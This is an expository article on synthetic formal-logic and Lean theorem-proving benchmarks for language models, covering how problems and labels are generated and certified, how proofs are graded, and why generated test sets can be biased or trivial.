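RuleTaker, like PropL, starts with random formulas and then runs a solver to check whether any of them follow from the others. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* objects that whoever runs the generator cannot choose which inference rules the proofs use, how deep they are or how many premises they need.

FLD instead uses forward generation: it builds the proof first, then presents the proof's starting assumptions and conclusion as the problem. The program picks a random rule and represents it as a small tree, with the conclusion at the root and the premises as leaves. To deepen the proof, it finds another rule that can take the root as a premise and attaches it there. To widen the proof, it picks a leaf and attaches a rule whose conclusion is that leaf.

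Suppose the program begins with modus ponens on F and F → G, which gives G. It can extend the root by using G together with a new premise, G → H, to derive H. It can then extend the leaf F by deriving it from F ∧ K. The finished proof has three steps:

1. From F ∧ K, derive F.
2. From F and F → G, derive G.
3. From G and G → H, derive H.

The problem consists of the leaves F ∧ K, F → G and G → H, and the hypothesis H. Each letter can stand for a longer formula, so the program replaces it with a random combination of up to three basic statements before translating the problem into English.

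It also adds distractors. Some are near copies of a real premise, such as (¬A ∧ B) → C next to (A ∧ B) → C, and others come from changing a word in a sentence. The most elaborate are the leaves of a separate proof tree, so a model that starts from them reaches an irrelevant conclusion. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) describes FLD×2, which uses more misleading distractors. If F → H is a premise, for example, a distractor might be F ∧ G → H, which a model can use only if it also has G. FLD×2 has about 50 rules, compared with 13 in FLD, and up to 20 distractors per problem.

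A positive label takes almost no work to produce with this method because the program has already built a valid proof of the hypothesis, and adding premises cannot invalidate it. A "disproved" label is equally easy to produce because the program uses the negation of the proof's root as the hypothesis, which the same proof refutes.

However, the method guarantees only that the planted proof exists. The planted depth, which is the length of that proof, may not be the length of the shortest proof. To produce problems with the third label, "unknown", the program deletes some of the leaves, which removes the planted proof but not necessarily every proof.

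The example shows how this can fail. Deleting F → G from the premises leaves F ∧ K and G → H, from which H does not follow. But if one of the distractors were K → G, we could derive K from F ∧ K, then G, then H, so the hypothesis would be provable and its label would be wrong.

This appears to be rare in practice. Juran and colleagues compared FLD×2's labels with a solver's answers on 455 problems and found no disagreement, so an error rate much above 0.7% is unlikely. Running the solver is still better than relying on the deletion.

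### Exploring from theorems that people have already proved

Each tactic in a Lean proof leads to a new state with its own assumptions and goal. In *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs*, Yin and Gao (2025) treat every such state as a possible theorem. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains over 100,000 theorems. Their program, LeanNavigator, starts from one of these, tries many tactics, and continues from the resulting states.

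One example begins with a * b * c = b * (a * c) for real numbers. Swapping a and b on the left gives b * a * c = b * (a * c). Regrouping the left side then makes both sides identical, which finishes the proof. The intermediate equation is also a theorem, and its proof takes only one step.

Choosing tactics is the difficult part, because most library theorems can also serve as tactics, and few of these hundreds of thousands of options apply to any given state. LeanNavigator first replaces the variable names in known tactics with placeholders, so that `rw [mul_comm a b]` and `rw [mul_comm x y]` become the same template. A small neural network then maps states and templates to points in a space, with each state near the templates that suit it. For a new state, the program takes the 100 nearest templates, fills in the available variables and assumptions, and tries up to 200 of the resulting tactics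 in Lean.

The program searches breadth-first, exploring states in the order it found them. It stops after 30 minutes or 200,000 steps per theorem. Yin and Gao then work backwards from the point where a proof is complete and keep every state that can reach it in at most eight tactics. If a state has several routes, they keep the shortest.

LeanNavigator looks up templates, which is much faster than having a language model write each tactic. In two minutes per theorem, it reached an average of 2,035 states, compared with 22 for ReProver, an earlier system that uses a language model to write tactics. LeanNavigator took 28 days to cover all of Mathlib and produced 4.7 million theorems.

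Lean has checked every step in these proofs, so the positive labels are as reliable as Lean itself. But the number of theorems overstates the variety. Another of Yin and Gao's examples starts from the rule for inverses in a group, (a * b)⁻¹ = b⁻¹ * a⁻¹, and rewrites it as

(a * b)⁻¹ = (a * b)⁻¹ * (a * b) * (b⁻¹ * a⁻¹).

This is a different statement, but the extra part on the right is an element multiplied by its inverse, which equals 1. Two rewriting steps bring back the original theorem. A model very familiar with the library could recognise the rule and have little left to work out. The limit of eight tactics is also a rough measure of difficulty, because a single tactic such as `simp`, Lean's automatic simplifier, can make many inferences.

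LeanNavigator produces no negative labels. If the program finds no route from a state to a finished proof, the state may be false, but it may also be nine tactics away from a proof or need a tactic that was not among the 200 the program tried.

### Showing that a statement does not follow

The most reliable negative labels come from areas of logic where a program can always find the answer. For small propositional problems, the program can try every combination of true and false. For larger ones, generators often use an SMT solver such as z3, which checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together and can handle some subjects, such as arithmetic, directly.

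Two questions to the solver are enough to label any hypothesis H:

| Can the premises and H all be true? | Can the premises and ¬H all be true? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | H follows |
| No | Yes | H is refuted |
| Yes | Yes | H is undetermined |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

The last row matters for generated problems because random distractors can contradict the real premises. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so both H and ¬H would be provable and the question would have no sensible answer.

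"Undetermined", which FLD calls "unknown", means that the premises are compatible with both H and ¬H. It is a definite result and doesn't mean that the solver failed. In the FLD example without F → G, the premises are F ∧ K and G → H. If F, G, H and K are all true, the premises and H hold. If F and K are true and G and H are false, the premises still hold but H doesn't. These two assignments prove that the label is right, and anyone can check them without trusting the solver that found them.

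Juran and colleagues' generator translates its problems into forms of logic that a solver can decide, such as first-order logic in which every predicate describes a single object, as "is tall" does. If the solver cannot settle a question, they drop the problem. Each problem whose premises leave the answer undetermined comes with finite countermodels, which a separate program evaluates directly. That program accepted all 540 certificates they tested and caught every deliberate corruption that made a certificate invalid.

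Full first-order logic has no decision procedure, so a program can only search for a countermodel, with no guarantee of finding one. A finite model finder tries structures with one element, then two, and so on. If it finds a countermodel, the negative label is certain. But some false statements have no finite countermodel. For example, "if a function from a set to itself never sends two elements to the same place, it reaches every element" is true of every finite set but fails for the whole numbers, where the function that adds 1 never reaches 0. A search through finite structures would therefore never end. The Equational Theories Project, which sorted 22 million implications between equations, encountered cases like this.

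Saturation can also produce negative labels if it finishes. When a prover with a complete set of rules has derived everything it can from the premises and the negated conclusion without finding a contradiction, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. A timeout does not establish this. Quesnel and Sileo say that their labels are certain "up to Vampire timeouts". This qualification mostly concerns the "False" answers, which are justified only if Vampire finished, since every "True" answer has a proof.

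PropL would need another kind of evidence that a formula is unprovable, because its logic is intuitionistic. A truth assignment that makes a formula false still shows that it is unprovable, as with p1 → p1 ∧ p2. But p ∨ ¬p is true under every assignment and still has no intuitionistic proof. Logicians show this with Kripke models, which describe stages of knowledge. Suppose a model has two stages, and p is established only at the later one. At the earlier stage, p does not hold yet, and ¬p does not hold because p is established later, so p ∨ ¬p fails there.

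For ordinary mathematics in Lean, the usual approach is to change a true theorem so that it becomes false. The program in *Learning to Disprove* removes one of a theorem's assumptions, and a model must then find a counterexample to the new statement. For instance, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the statement is false, and 2 is the counterexample. Any counterexample must violate the removed assumption, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it, and this gives the model a hint about where to look.

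The program produced about 575,000 candidates in this way, but not all of them are false. It first discards any assumptions that the original proof does not use. The proof may still use an assumption that the theorem doesn't need, and removing that assumption leaves the statement true. *Learning to Disprove* therefore treats a candidate as false only after Lean has checked a specific counterexample. Automatic tools such as Nitpick for the proof assistant Isabelle and Plausible for Lean can find some counterexamples, but they work less well on more abstract mathematics.

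### Errors outside the proof

A correct proof guarantees the answer only for the formula given to the prover. The generator still has to print the problem, store the answer and score replies, and any of these steps can go wrong. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning Core*, looked for such errors in two other popular collections of generated problems. They confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine of SynLogic's generators. For example, one SynLogic generator could display constraints that contradicted its stored solution, and one Reasoning Gym task gave full marks for any non-blank answer.

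One check for faulty problems was to give a fairly weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the easiest version of every task. When it did not get full marks, a stronger model and then a person checked whether the problem was at fault. This cannot catch a scorer that gives full marks to wrong answers, because only answers that lose marks are examined, so models also reviewed the source code.

Sileo and colleagues do not present this as a ranking. They had repeatedly corrected their own tasks before looking at anyone else's, and their early reviews had found errors in their own tasks too, including places where ordinary mathematical notation and Python treat arithmetic differently. Lacombe and colleagues likewise warn that a small fraction of their examples may be wrong despite the checks. Such errors are less likely in PropL and LeanNavigator because the model can be given the same statement that Lean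 checks.

| Method | Example | What it guarantees | What it misses | Where negative labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample a statement, then search | PropL | A proof in Lean for every theorem, and an equal chance for every formula of the same size | Theorems whose proofs the restricted search cannot reach | A complete search or a countermodel; a failed search is not enough |
| Saturate a set of axioms | E with TPTP axioms | A recorded derivation for every theorem | Consequences that E does not reach in time or that the filter rejects | Altered sets of premises, which Vampire checks within a time limit |
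| Build the proof first | FLD and FLD×2 | A valid proof with the chosen rules and depth | Other proofs, which may be shorter | Deleted premises, which need a solver check to be certain |
| Explore from existing theorems | LeanNavigator | A proof in Lean of at most eight tactics | Theorems far from anything in the library | None |

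## How is a model's answer checked?

A grader can compare a model's answer with the recorded label, or ask for a certificate and check that instead. Checking certificates is more work, but it doesn't require an answer key, and a lucky guess is much less likely to pass.

### How far guessing gets

On 100 true-or-false questions with equally many of each, a coin toss scores 60 or more about 3% of the time. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

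k + (1 − k)/2.

A model that can solve 60% of true-or-false questions and guesses the rest at random will score 80% on average. This is only a rough guide because models rarely guess at random, and hunches that are right slightly more than half the time would raise the score further. Guessing is also easier when the set has more of one answer than the other. The SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a competition about implications between equations, has a practice set with 24 true implications and 45 false ones, so always answering "false" scores 65%.

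Guessing a proof is much harder. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and only one of 20 possible moves works at each step. Random choices would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts. The real odds are better because a theorem can have many proofs. A model can also guess a very short proof by luck. In the proof of p1 → p1 ∨ p2, the only real choice is whether to prove the left or right side of p1 ∨ p2.

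Asking for a certificate rules out lucky guesses but not simple search, because small counterexamples are easy to find by trying every possible operation table. An operation on two elements has a table with four entries, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. For three elements, there are 3⁹ = 19,683. According to the competition's tutorial, a brute-force search of this kind solves 40–50% of the main practice set without using a language model. Half of that set's 1,000 implications are false, so the search finds counterexamples for most of the false ones.

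### The SAIR judge

The competition is about magmas. A magma is a set with one binary operation, written ◇ here, about which nothing else is assumed. Each problem gives two equations, E₁ and E₂, and asks whether E₂ holds in every magma where E₁ holds. A yes or no was enough in Stage 1, but Stage 2 requires a certificate in Lean. Contestants submit a Python program (the solver) that can call a language model the organisers have chosen.

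The solver sends a verdict and some Lean code to a program called the judge. The judge writes the statement to be proved, called `Goal`, so contestants cannot replace the theorem with an easier one. If the verdict is "true", `Goal` states that every magma satisfying E₁ also satisfies E₂. If it is "false", `Goal` states that some magma satisfies E₁ but not E₂. The solver's code has to define a term called `submission` that proves `Goal`. If the verdict is wrong, `Goal` is false, so no valid proof exists.

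For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x. A certificate for this can be very short:

```lean
import JudgeProblem

def submission : Goal := by
  intro G _ h x
  exact h x x
```

The `intro` line introduces an arbitrary magma G, the assumption h that x = x ◇ y for all x and y, and an element x. Using x for both variables in h gives x = x ◇ x.

The same equation does not imply x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The certificate for "false" gives the familiar two-element countermodel:

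```lean
import JudgeProblem
import JudgeFinOp.MemoFinOp
import JudgeDecide.DecideBang
open MemoFinOp

def submission : Goal := by
  -- the operation returns its left-hand input
  let m : Magma (Fin 2) := { op := finOpTable "[[0,0],[1,1]]" }
  -- offer this magma as the counterexample
  refine ⟨Fin 2, m, ?_⟩
  -- check every case
  decideFin!
```

`Fin 2` is the set {0, 1}, and each inner list is a row of the operation's table. The tactic `decideFin!` confirms that the first equation holds for all four pairs and that the second fails for at least one.

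A few of these implications have only infinite counterexamples, so checking every case is impossible. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes a solver that handles some of them with an operation on the natural numbers. The solver's certificate must include a general proof that the operation satisfies E₁, followed by specific numbers for which E₂ fails.

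The judge returns one of five results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `accepted` | The code proves `Goal` and uses only what the rules allow |
| `unparsed` | The answer is not valid JSON, the required data format |
| `malformed` | The answer is valid JSON but has the wrong structure |
| `incomplete_proof` | The code uses a placeholder such as `sorry`, or a banned axiom or other dependency |
| `incorrect` | Lean rejects the proof |

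There is no partial credit. The judge searches the code for banned words and inspects what the finished proof depends on, because a contestant could hide an axiom in a helper definition. The organisers test this part of the judge with 79 cases. Some are attempts to get an axiom past the judge or fake its output, and others are valid proofs that the judge used to reject.

The ban on extra axioms matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof. If a file declares a statement as an axiom, anyone can "prove" the statement by citing it. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their program reported 199 unsafe uses of axioms or `sorry` in ProverBench, which has 325 problems.

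### What an accepted proof leaves open

A proof can pass the kernel check even if the formal statement does not express the intended question, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many ways for the two to differ. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without causing an error. One problem had contradictory assumptions, so its proof was trivial.

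Their programs flagged 4,833 possible defects across 13 versions of the five collections. For 398 of these, they proved mechanically that something was wrong, for example with a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Some versions overlap, so these figures are not error rates.

Defects in a problem's formal statement can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two Lean provers on 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable, and neither solved any. After corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. On another collection, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

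Judging whether a statement is faithful takes mathematical knowledge, and even an audit can get it wrong. One of the paper's main examples is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version leaves out the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional. This makes the Lean version more general than the exercise but still true, because the theorem also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces given the axiom of choice, which is standard in Lean's mathematics library. The paper incorrectly describes the assumption as necessary.

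*Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) deals with the problem by having people compare the riskiest statements with the original mathematics. The magma problems hardly need this check, because they start as equations and the judge translates every equation into Lean in the same way.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. A Lean (2026) release of 22 July fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another Lean release six days later fixed a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted, from which any theorem can be proved. Exploiting either bug required deliberately hostile code, so an honest proof is very unlikely to have benefited from them. The SAIR organisers later upgraded the judge's version of Lean, and Ma and colleagues reran all their tests.

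### NDL and its tolerant checker

Arkoudas and Batzoglou call ProofGrid's simplified proof language NDL. A proof in it can do only three things: apply one of 24 rules, make a temporary assumption, or put several steps in sequence. This proof derives C ∨ D from A ∧ B and B → C:

```
assert premise-1 := (A & B)
assert premise-2 := (B ==> C)
{
  B BY right-and on premise-1;
  C BY mp on premise-2, B;
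  (C | D) BY left-either on C, D
}
```

The rule `right-and` takes the right half of an "and", `mp` is modus ponens, and `left-either` builds an "or" from its left side. The checker keeps a list of available formulas. The list begins with the two premises, and each step adds its conclusion. If `mp` used a formula not on the list, the proof would fail.

NDL has no automation, so every inference is visible. In Lean, by contrast, a single call to the tactic `nlinarith` can stand for thousands of elementary inferences. Models have also seen very little NDL in training, so familiarity helps them less than it would in Lean. But models make mistakes in an unfamiliar language that they might not make in a familiar one.

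ProofGrid has both a strict checker and a tolerant one. The tolerant checker first repairs the syntax, for example by adding a missing semicolon or replacing square brackets with round ones. It then checks the proof step by step, allowing small errors in the use of rules. It treats ¬¬A as A and B ∧ A as A ∧ B, and it accepts `left-and` in place of `right-and` or the reverse.

Suppose a model wrote `left-and` in the first step above. The strict checker would reject the proof, because `left-and` gives A but the model claimed B. The tolerant checker would accept it, because B does follow from A ∧ B. Both would reject a step that used `mp` on premise-2 and B to conclude D, because D doesn't follow from them.

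Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct strategy for one problem but failed to write it correctly in NDL. NDL parses p & q & r as p & (q & r), so applying `left-and` gives p. The model instead grouped the formula as (p & q) & r and gave the result as p & q.

When a proof fails even the tolerant check, the checker reports the first error that this check does not allow. The proof might use a formula that is not available, apply a rule to the wrong kind of formula, or reach the wrong conclusion through valid steps. It may also contain later errors that are not reported.

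The strict score measures whether a model can find an argument and write it down exactly as the rules require. The tolerant score comes closer to measuring only whether the model can find the argument. On the simplest proof-writing task, the tolerant score is 19 percentage points higher on average. The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. Claude Opus 4 beat DeepSeek-R1-0528 by 38% to 21% under strict checking, but DeepSeek was slightly ahead under tolerant checking, at 60% to 57%.

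Arkoudas and Batzoglou see merit in both measures. Even a brilliant logician would probably make small mistakes when first using a new formal language. But the prompt describes the whole language and includes examples, so failing to follow a few clear rules is arguably a failure of reasoning too. Which score matters depends on how it will be used. Software that relies on a proof needs one that passes the strict check, but a study of how models reason would lose information if it treated a misplaced bracket like a false inference.

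A tolerant checker needs correct code for each kind of repair it makes, and someone has to decide when repairing a proof becomes writing it. In one rejected proof, a model showed that one case led to the conclusion and the other to a contradiction. That is enough to prove the conclusion, but the rule for cases requires both to end in the same formula. Arkoudas and Batzoglou counted the proof as a failure because fixing it would have meant supplying part of the argument.

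Strict checking can also produce a score that doesn't measure reasoning. An early version of Ma and colleagues' solver scored 0 out of 800 on one set of problems because the equations used an asterisk for the operation and the solver could read only ◇. Once it could read both symbols, it scored 800 out of 800.

### Attempts, budgets, feedback and solvers

Scores for Lean provers usually come with the number of attempts allowed per problem. A "pass@32" score is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. This is reasonable for proofs because Lean can check which attempt worked. It would make no sense for true-or-false questions, since two attempts are enough to give both answers.

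A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 5% chance of proving each theorem on each independent attempt, it has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of proving a given theorem at least once in 32 attempts. A model that always proves the same 5% of the theorems and never proves the others also averages 5% per attempt, but it would still score 5% after 32 attempts. A pass@32 score alone therefore doesn't show how reliable a model is on a single attempt.

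Models given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of computation. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Pythagoras-Prover* that their model with 4 billion parameters scored 86.1% on MiniF2F at pass@32, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 167 times as large. In another comparison, a rival system used extra computation to correct its failed proofs, so they gave their model 64 attempts to roughly match the computation used.

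The SAIR competition has two tracks, which give the same solver very different conditions:

| | Solo | Marathon (standard settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per run | 1 | 100 |
| Time | 3,600 seconds for the problem | 30,000 seconds for all 100 |
| Language model output | Up to 65,536 tokens per call | About 3.3 million tokens in total |
| Feedback from the judge | Yes | No |

In Marathon, the time limit averages 300 seconds per problem, and the solver must decide which problems get more. Its score therefore depends partly on how well it identifies the easy ones.

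A failure caused by a time limit can look like an inability to reason. The competition's language model is gpt-oss-120b, and the SAIR Foundation set its reasoning effort to medium because at the high setting it sometimes used up all its time on a hard problem and returned nothing. The checker's time limit can also cause failures. One of Ma and colleagues' certificates for an infinite magma took about 330 seconds to compile and failed a trial that allowed 120 seconds for each phase of checking. It passed when each phase was allowed 300 seconds, which matches the judge's limit. A rewritten version compiled in about three seconds.

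In Solo, a rejected proof comes back with Lean's error message, which the solver can pass to the language model. The competition's tutorial includes a problem that the model solved this way on its fourth try, after 77 seconds. Mathematicians who use Lean also work from its error messages, so this is a realistic test of proving theorems with Lean's help. It is a weaker test of whether a model can produce a correct proof unaided, because the score does not show the earlier failed attempts.

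Access to other programs affects the meaning of a score most. Ma and colleagues' solver produced accepted certificates for all 1,889 public problems without calling the language model. It searches for counterexamples with algebraic formulas and small tables, and for proofs with a version of the saturation method that theorem provers use. *Rózsa* (2026) describes another solver that looks for counterexamples by trying formulas with a few coefficients. Results like these measure the search programs, not how well gpt-oss-120b reasons.

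Lean has a public leaderboard that similarly accepts any solution that passes an automatic correctness check, so it can show which problems people and AI systems are able to solve by any means. ProofGrid tests language models without outside tools and leaves out problems they could hand to a standard solver, so a high score is better evidence of the model's own ability.

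## What happens when problems can be generated without limit?

A generator can produce a million theorems as easily as a thousand, but someone first has to decide which theorems it is likely to produce. More problems make a score more precise, but the score still depends on that choice, so even a million problems may not make a fair test of reasoning.

### There is no neutral way to pick a theorem

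No procedure can choose from all theorems so that each is equally likely. There are infinitely many formulas, even with one letter and one connective. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they would add up to zero if each were zero, and to more than 1 if each were the same positive number.

Logicians measure how common a property is among formulas by its density. They find the share of formulas of a given length that have the property, then see what that share approaches as the length grows. Grygiel, Idziak and Zaionc (2018), in *How big is BCI fragment of BCK logic*, point out that density does not add up as a probability should, because each single formula has density 0 but the set of all formulas has density 1. Density therefore describes what very long formulas are like, but a program cannot use it to pick a formula at random.

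A tautology is a formula that is true for every combination of true and false values of its letters. The probability that a formula is a tautology is defined only once its length and the number of letters are fixed, and it also depends on which connectives are allowed (Eom, 2020, *Computing the Density of Tautologies in Propositional Logic*).

Every generator has to choose which formulas to sample from. PropL, for example, samples uniformly from formulas with exactly 16 connectives in its own notation. The resulting theorems are representative only of theorems of that size in that notation, so An and colleagues go too far in calling them "representative of the propositional logic theorems in general". The same model might score differently on an equally uniform sample of formulas with 40 connectives, or of formulas without True and False.

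People who write problems by hand also favour some kinds over others, usually without saying so. The choices built into a generator are at least written in code, where other researchers can see and change them.

### Most random theorems can be trivial

The clearest results are about formulas whose only connective is →. Every such formula is a list of premises followed by a single letter, the goal:

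A₁ → (A₂ → (… → (Aₚ → g)))

The formula is a simple tautology if one of the premises is just the letter g. For example, (p → q) → (r → (q → r)) has the premises p → q, r and q, and its goal is r. The Lean proof names the second premise and uses it:

```lean
theorem simple (p q r : Prop) : (p → q) → r → q → r := by
  intro _ h _
  exact h
```

With k different letters available, the share of formulas that are simple tautologies tends to

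(4k + 1)/(2k + 1)²

as the formulas get longer. For k = 2 this is 9/25, or 36%. For k = 10 it is 41/441, or about 9.3%.

For large k the share is close to 1/k, because a random formula longer than one letter has, on average, exactly one single-letter premise, and each such premise has a 1/k chance of matching the goal. With three letters, for example, a → (b → c) has two single-letter premises and (a → b) → c has none.

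Simple tautologies become rarer as the number of letters, k, grows, but other tautologies become rarer even faster. Fournier, Gardy and colleagues proved in *Classical and intuitionistic logic are asymptotically identical* (2007) that almost all tautologies are simple when k is large.

The proof works by finding enough formulas that are clearly not tautologies. Suppose that no premise ends in the goal letter. Making the goal false and every other letter true then makes all the premises true, so the formula is false. The share of formulas like this tends to k(k − 1)/(k + 1)². A second, more complicated kind of non-tautology adds 2k(k − 1)²/(k + 2)⁴. Everything that remains might be a tautology, which gives an upper limit:

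| Letters available | Simple tautologies | All tautologies | Share of tautologies that are simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.0% | at most 76.2% | at least 47% |
| 10 | 9.3% | at most 17.8% | at least 52% |
| 100 | 0.99% | at most 1.14% | at least 87% |

These figures are limits for very long formulas, so they are only a guide to the formulas in an actual test. In *Almost All Classical Theorems Are Intuitionistic*, Lescanne (2021) generated 20,000 random implication formulas, each with 100 letter positions. Only 759 were classical tautologies, and 733 of those (96.6%) were what Lescanne calls "cheap".

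An easy theorem is one that a few mechanical checks can prove. The program looks for the goal among the premises, or for a pair of premises a and a → g that give the goal g by modus ponens. It also deletes any premise that is itself an easy theorem, since such a premise adds nothing, and does the same inside the remaining premises. For example, ((p → p) → q) → q becomes the simple tautology q → q when the program deletes p → p, which is always true.

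A million theorems from this source would therefore consist mostly of the same few arguments with different irrelevant material around them, so a model could prove nearly all of them without having to plan a proof.

These results do not automatically apply to PropL, which has more connectives. With implication alone and many letters, almost all classical tautologies are also theorems of intuitionistic logic, but *In the full propositional logic, 5/8 of classical tautologies are intuitionistically valid* (Genitrini and Kozik, 2012) shows that the share tends to 5/8 with the full set of connectives. Every simple tautology is an intuitionistic theorem, so at least 3/8 of the tautologies in the full system are not simple.

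PropL's notation has shortcuts of its own, however. Whatever A is, the formulas A ∨ True, True ∨ A, A → True and False → A are all provable at a glance. Among formulas with 16 connectives, the right-hand side of the main connective is a single symbol in 17 out of 62 cases, and the same goes for the left-hand side. With five letters, that symbol is True one time in seven and False one time in seven. Each connective comes up a third of the time, so the share of formulas with one of these four shapes is

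17/62 × 4/21 ≈ 5.2%.

These formulas are all provable, so they must make up a larger share of provable formulas than of all formulas. An and colleagues chose theorems with long proofs for their harder test set, so that set should contain few of these formulas.

### Too many statements with the same answer

Lescanne's sample also shows why asking a model whether random formulas are provable is a poor test. In that sample, 96.2% of the formulas are not even classical tautologies, so a model that always answered "no" would score at least 96.2%.

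Keeping equal numbers of tautologies and non-tautologies is feasible, although the program has to generate about 26 formulas for every tautology it finds. This balances the answers but does not remove trivial problems. On the balanced test, a program that answered "yes" exactly when a formula was trivial to prove would get 96.6% of the tautologies and all of the non-tautologies right, for a score of about 98.3%.

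The form of the statements can matter more than their size. In *Catalan Satisfiability Problem*, Genitrini and Mailler (2013) study random formulas that combine letters and their negations using "and" and "or". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its letters makes it true. When the number of available letters grows with the formula's length, the probability that the formula is satisfiable tends to 1. If a test asked whether long formulas of this kind are satisfiable, the answer would almost always be "yes".

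A random 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions that must all hold, each joining three letters or negated letters with "or". Almost every large problem is satisfiable when the ratio of conditions to letters is well below a critical value, and almost none is when the ratio is well above it. A generator that works close to that value can produce both satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems without discarding most of its problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe an earlier test, NLSat, that samples from this region because the problems there are computationally hard.

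### Different names for the same problem

The formulas p → p and q → q differ only in the name of a letter, and such duplicates are very common among short formulas. With five letters and five positions to put them in, there are 43,750 implication formulas. By Lescanne's count, only 728 of these are different after matching formulas that are the same up to renaming, so each problem appears in about 60 versions on average. A generator that printed a million formulas of this size would produce at most 728 different problems.

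Exact duplicates are not a concern for long formulas. There are 3.5 × 10²⁹ formulas with 16 connectives and five letters. Each has at most 120 versions that differ only in how the letters are named, so at least about 2.9 × 10²⁷ formulas remain if those versions are counted as one. The chance that any two of PropL's 200,000 theorems match by accident is practically zero.

It is harder to detect when two problems that look different need the same argument. Swapping the sides of an "and" or adding an irrelevant premise makes a new formula, so counting distinct formulas doesn't show how many distinct ideas a collection tests.

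### How ProofGrid filters its problems

The simplest proof-writing task in ProofGrid has 400 problems, which show what filtering can and cannot do. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's program builds the premises and the goal as random formula trees, up to a maximum depth. It keeps a problem only if it meets five conditions:

1. All the formulas are different.
2. The premises imply the goal.
3. The goal no longer follows if any one premise is removed.
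4. Every letter in the goal also appears in the premises.
5. The premises do not contradict each other, and the goal is not a tautology.

A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a propositional formula can be true, checks the second, third and fifth conditions.

The filters remove every problem in which the goal is one of the premises. Suppose the premises are p → q, r and q, and the goal is r. The premise r alone proves the goal, so the other two are unnecessary and the problem fails the third condition. If r were the only premise, it would be the same formula as the goal, and the problem would fail the first condition.

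The program also removes duplicates. It sorts the premises, combines them with the goal into one formula, and treats two problems as the same if these formulas differ only in their letters. For instance, it recognises that these two problems are the same:

- From A → B, B → C and ¬C, prove ¬A.
- From C → D, ¬E and D → E, prove ¬C.

If the sorting is alphabetical, some duplicates can still get through, because the order of the premises depends on the names. With the names C, B and A, the first problem has the premises C → B, B → A and ¬A. Sorting puts B → A first, so the combined formula no longer matches.

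The filters also leave some very easy problems. Proving B ∧ A from A ∧ B meets all five conditions. One of the 400 problems contains the formula (E ∧ ¬E) ∨ (B → F), which is equivalent to B → F because E ∧ ¬E can never be true. For at least one problem in 20, some model found a one-line proof, though the median length of the shortest correct proof was 19 lines.

Filtering also affects what the problems test. The third condition removes every irrelevant premise, which is sensible for a test of proof writing, but the scores therefore show little about how well a model copes with distractors.

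### More problems make a score more precise

If a model solves a share p of n randomly generated problems, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60% of ProofGrid's 400 problems under strict checking, so the margin of error on its score is about 4.8 percentage points. With a million problems, 2,500 times as many, the margin would shrink by a factor of 50, to about 0.1 points.

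This precision is useful for comparing models. A difference of two points between two models could easily be due to chance with 400 problems, but with a million it would almost certainly reflect a real difference on problems from that generator.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that their intervals concern a model's true accuracy "on that task distribution", which is an important limit. Their typical problem has three letters, so there are only eight combinations of true and false to consider. A problem contains 4.1 "and"s on average but only 0.28 "if and only if"s. A model that could not handle "if and only if" at all would therefore lose fewer points than one that could not handle "and", even if the same program generated a million more problems.

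Suppose that a model solves 90% of small problems and 30% of large ones. One generator makes 80% of its problems small, and another makes 80% of them large:

| | Expected score | Margin with 400 problems | Margin with 1,000,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly small problems | 78% | ±4.1 points | ±0.08 points |
| Mostly large problems | 42% | ±4.8 points | ±0.10 points |

Both scores are correct and, with a million problems, very precise. They differ by 36 points because they measure different things, and neither measures the model's general ability at logic.

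A large sample offers a partial remedy. With a million problems, researchers can report separate scores by problem size, connective or proof length, and each group will still be large enough for a reliable figure. A reader who cares mostly about large problems can look at the score for those. This only works for problems that the generator sometimes produces, and PropL has no theorems with 17 connectives, however long the program runs.

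### Fresh problems and practice

A generator can produce new problems that no model can have memorized, but it can also produce training problems. An and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on proofs of 109,887 PropL theorems, including the dead ends. The model then proved all 1,000 of the other theorems it was tested on, which had proofs in the same range of lengths. It proposed one step at a time, and Lean returned the result of each step. Any step that Lean rejected ended the attempt.

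The model could not have memorized these proofs, and Lean checked every step, so the model had learned to prove theorems of this kind. Its success rate fell from 100% on these fresh problems to 88.7% on 1,000 harder theorems from the same generator, which had longer proofs. A version trained on the same theorems but without the dead ends proved 59.3% of the harder ones. Some of these failures may be due to a limit of 1,500 words on each attempt, which matters more for longer proofs.

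A score on fresh problems is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model was trained on. A model trained on a generator's output may score higher on new problems from that generator than a model that was not, without being better at logic in general. Developers do not always disclose their training data, which may also include similar problems from a different generator.

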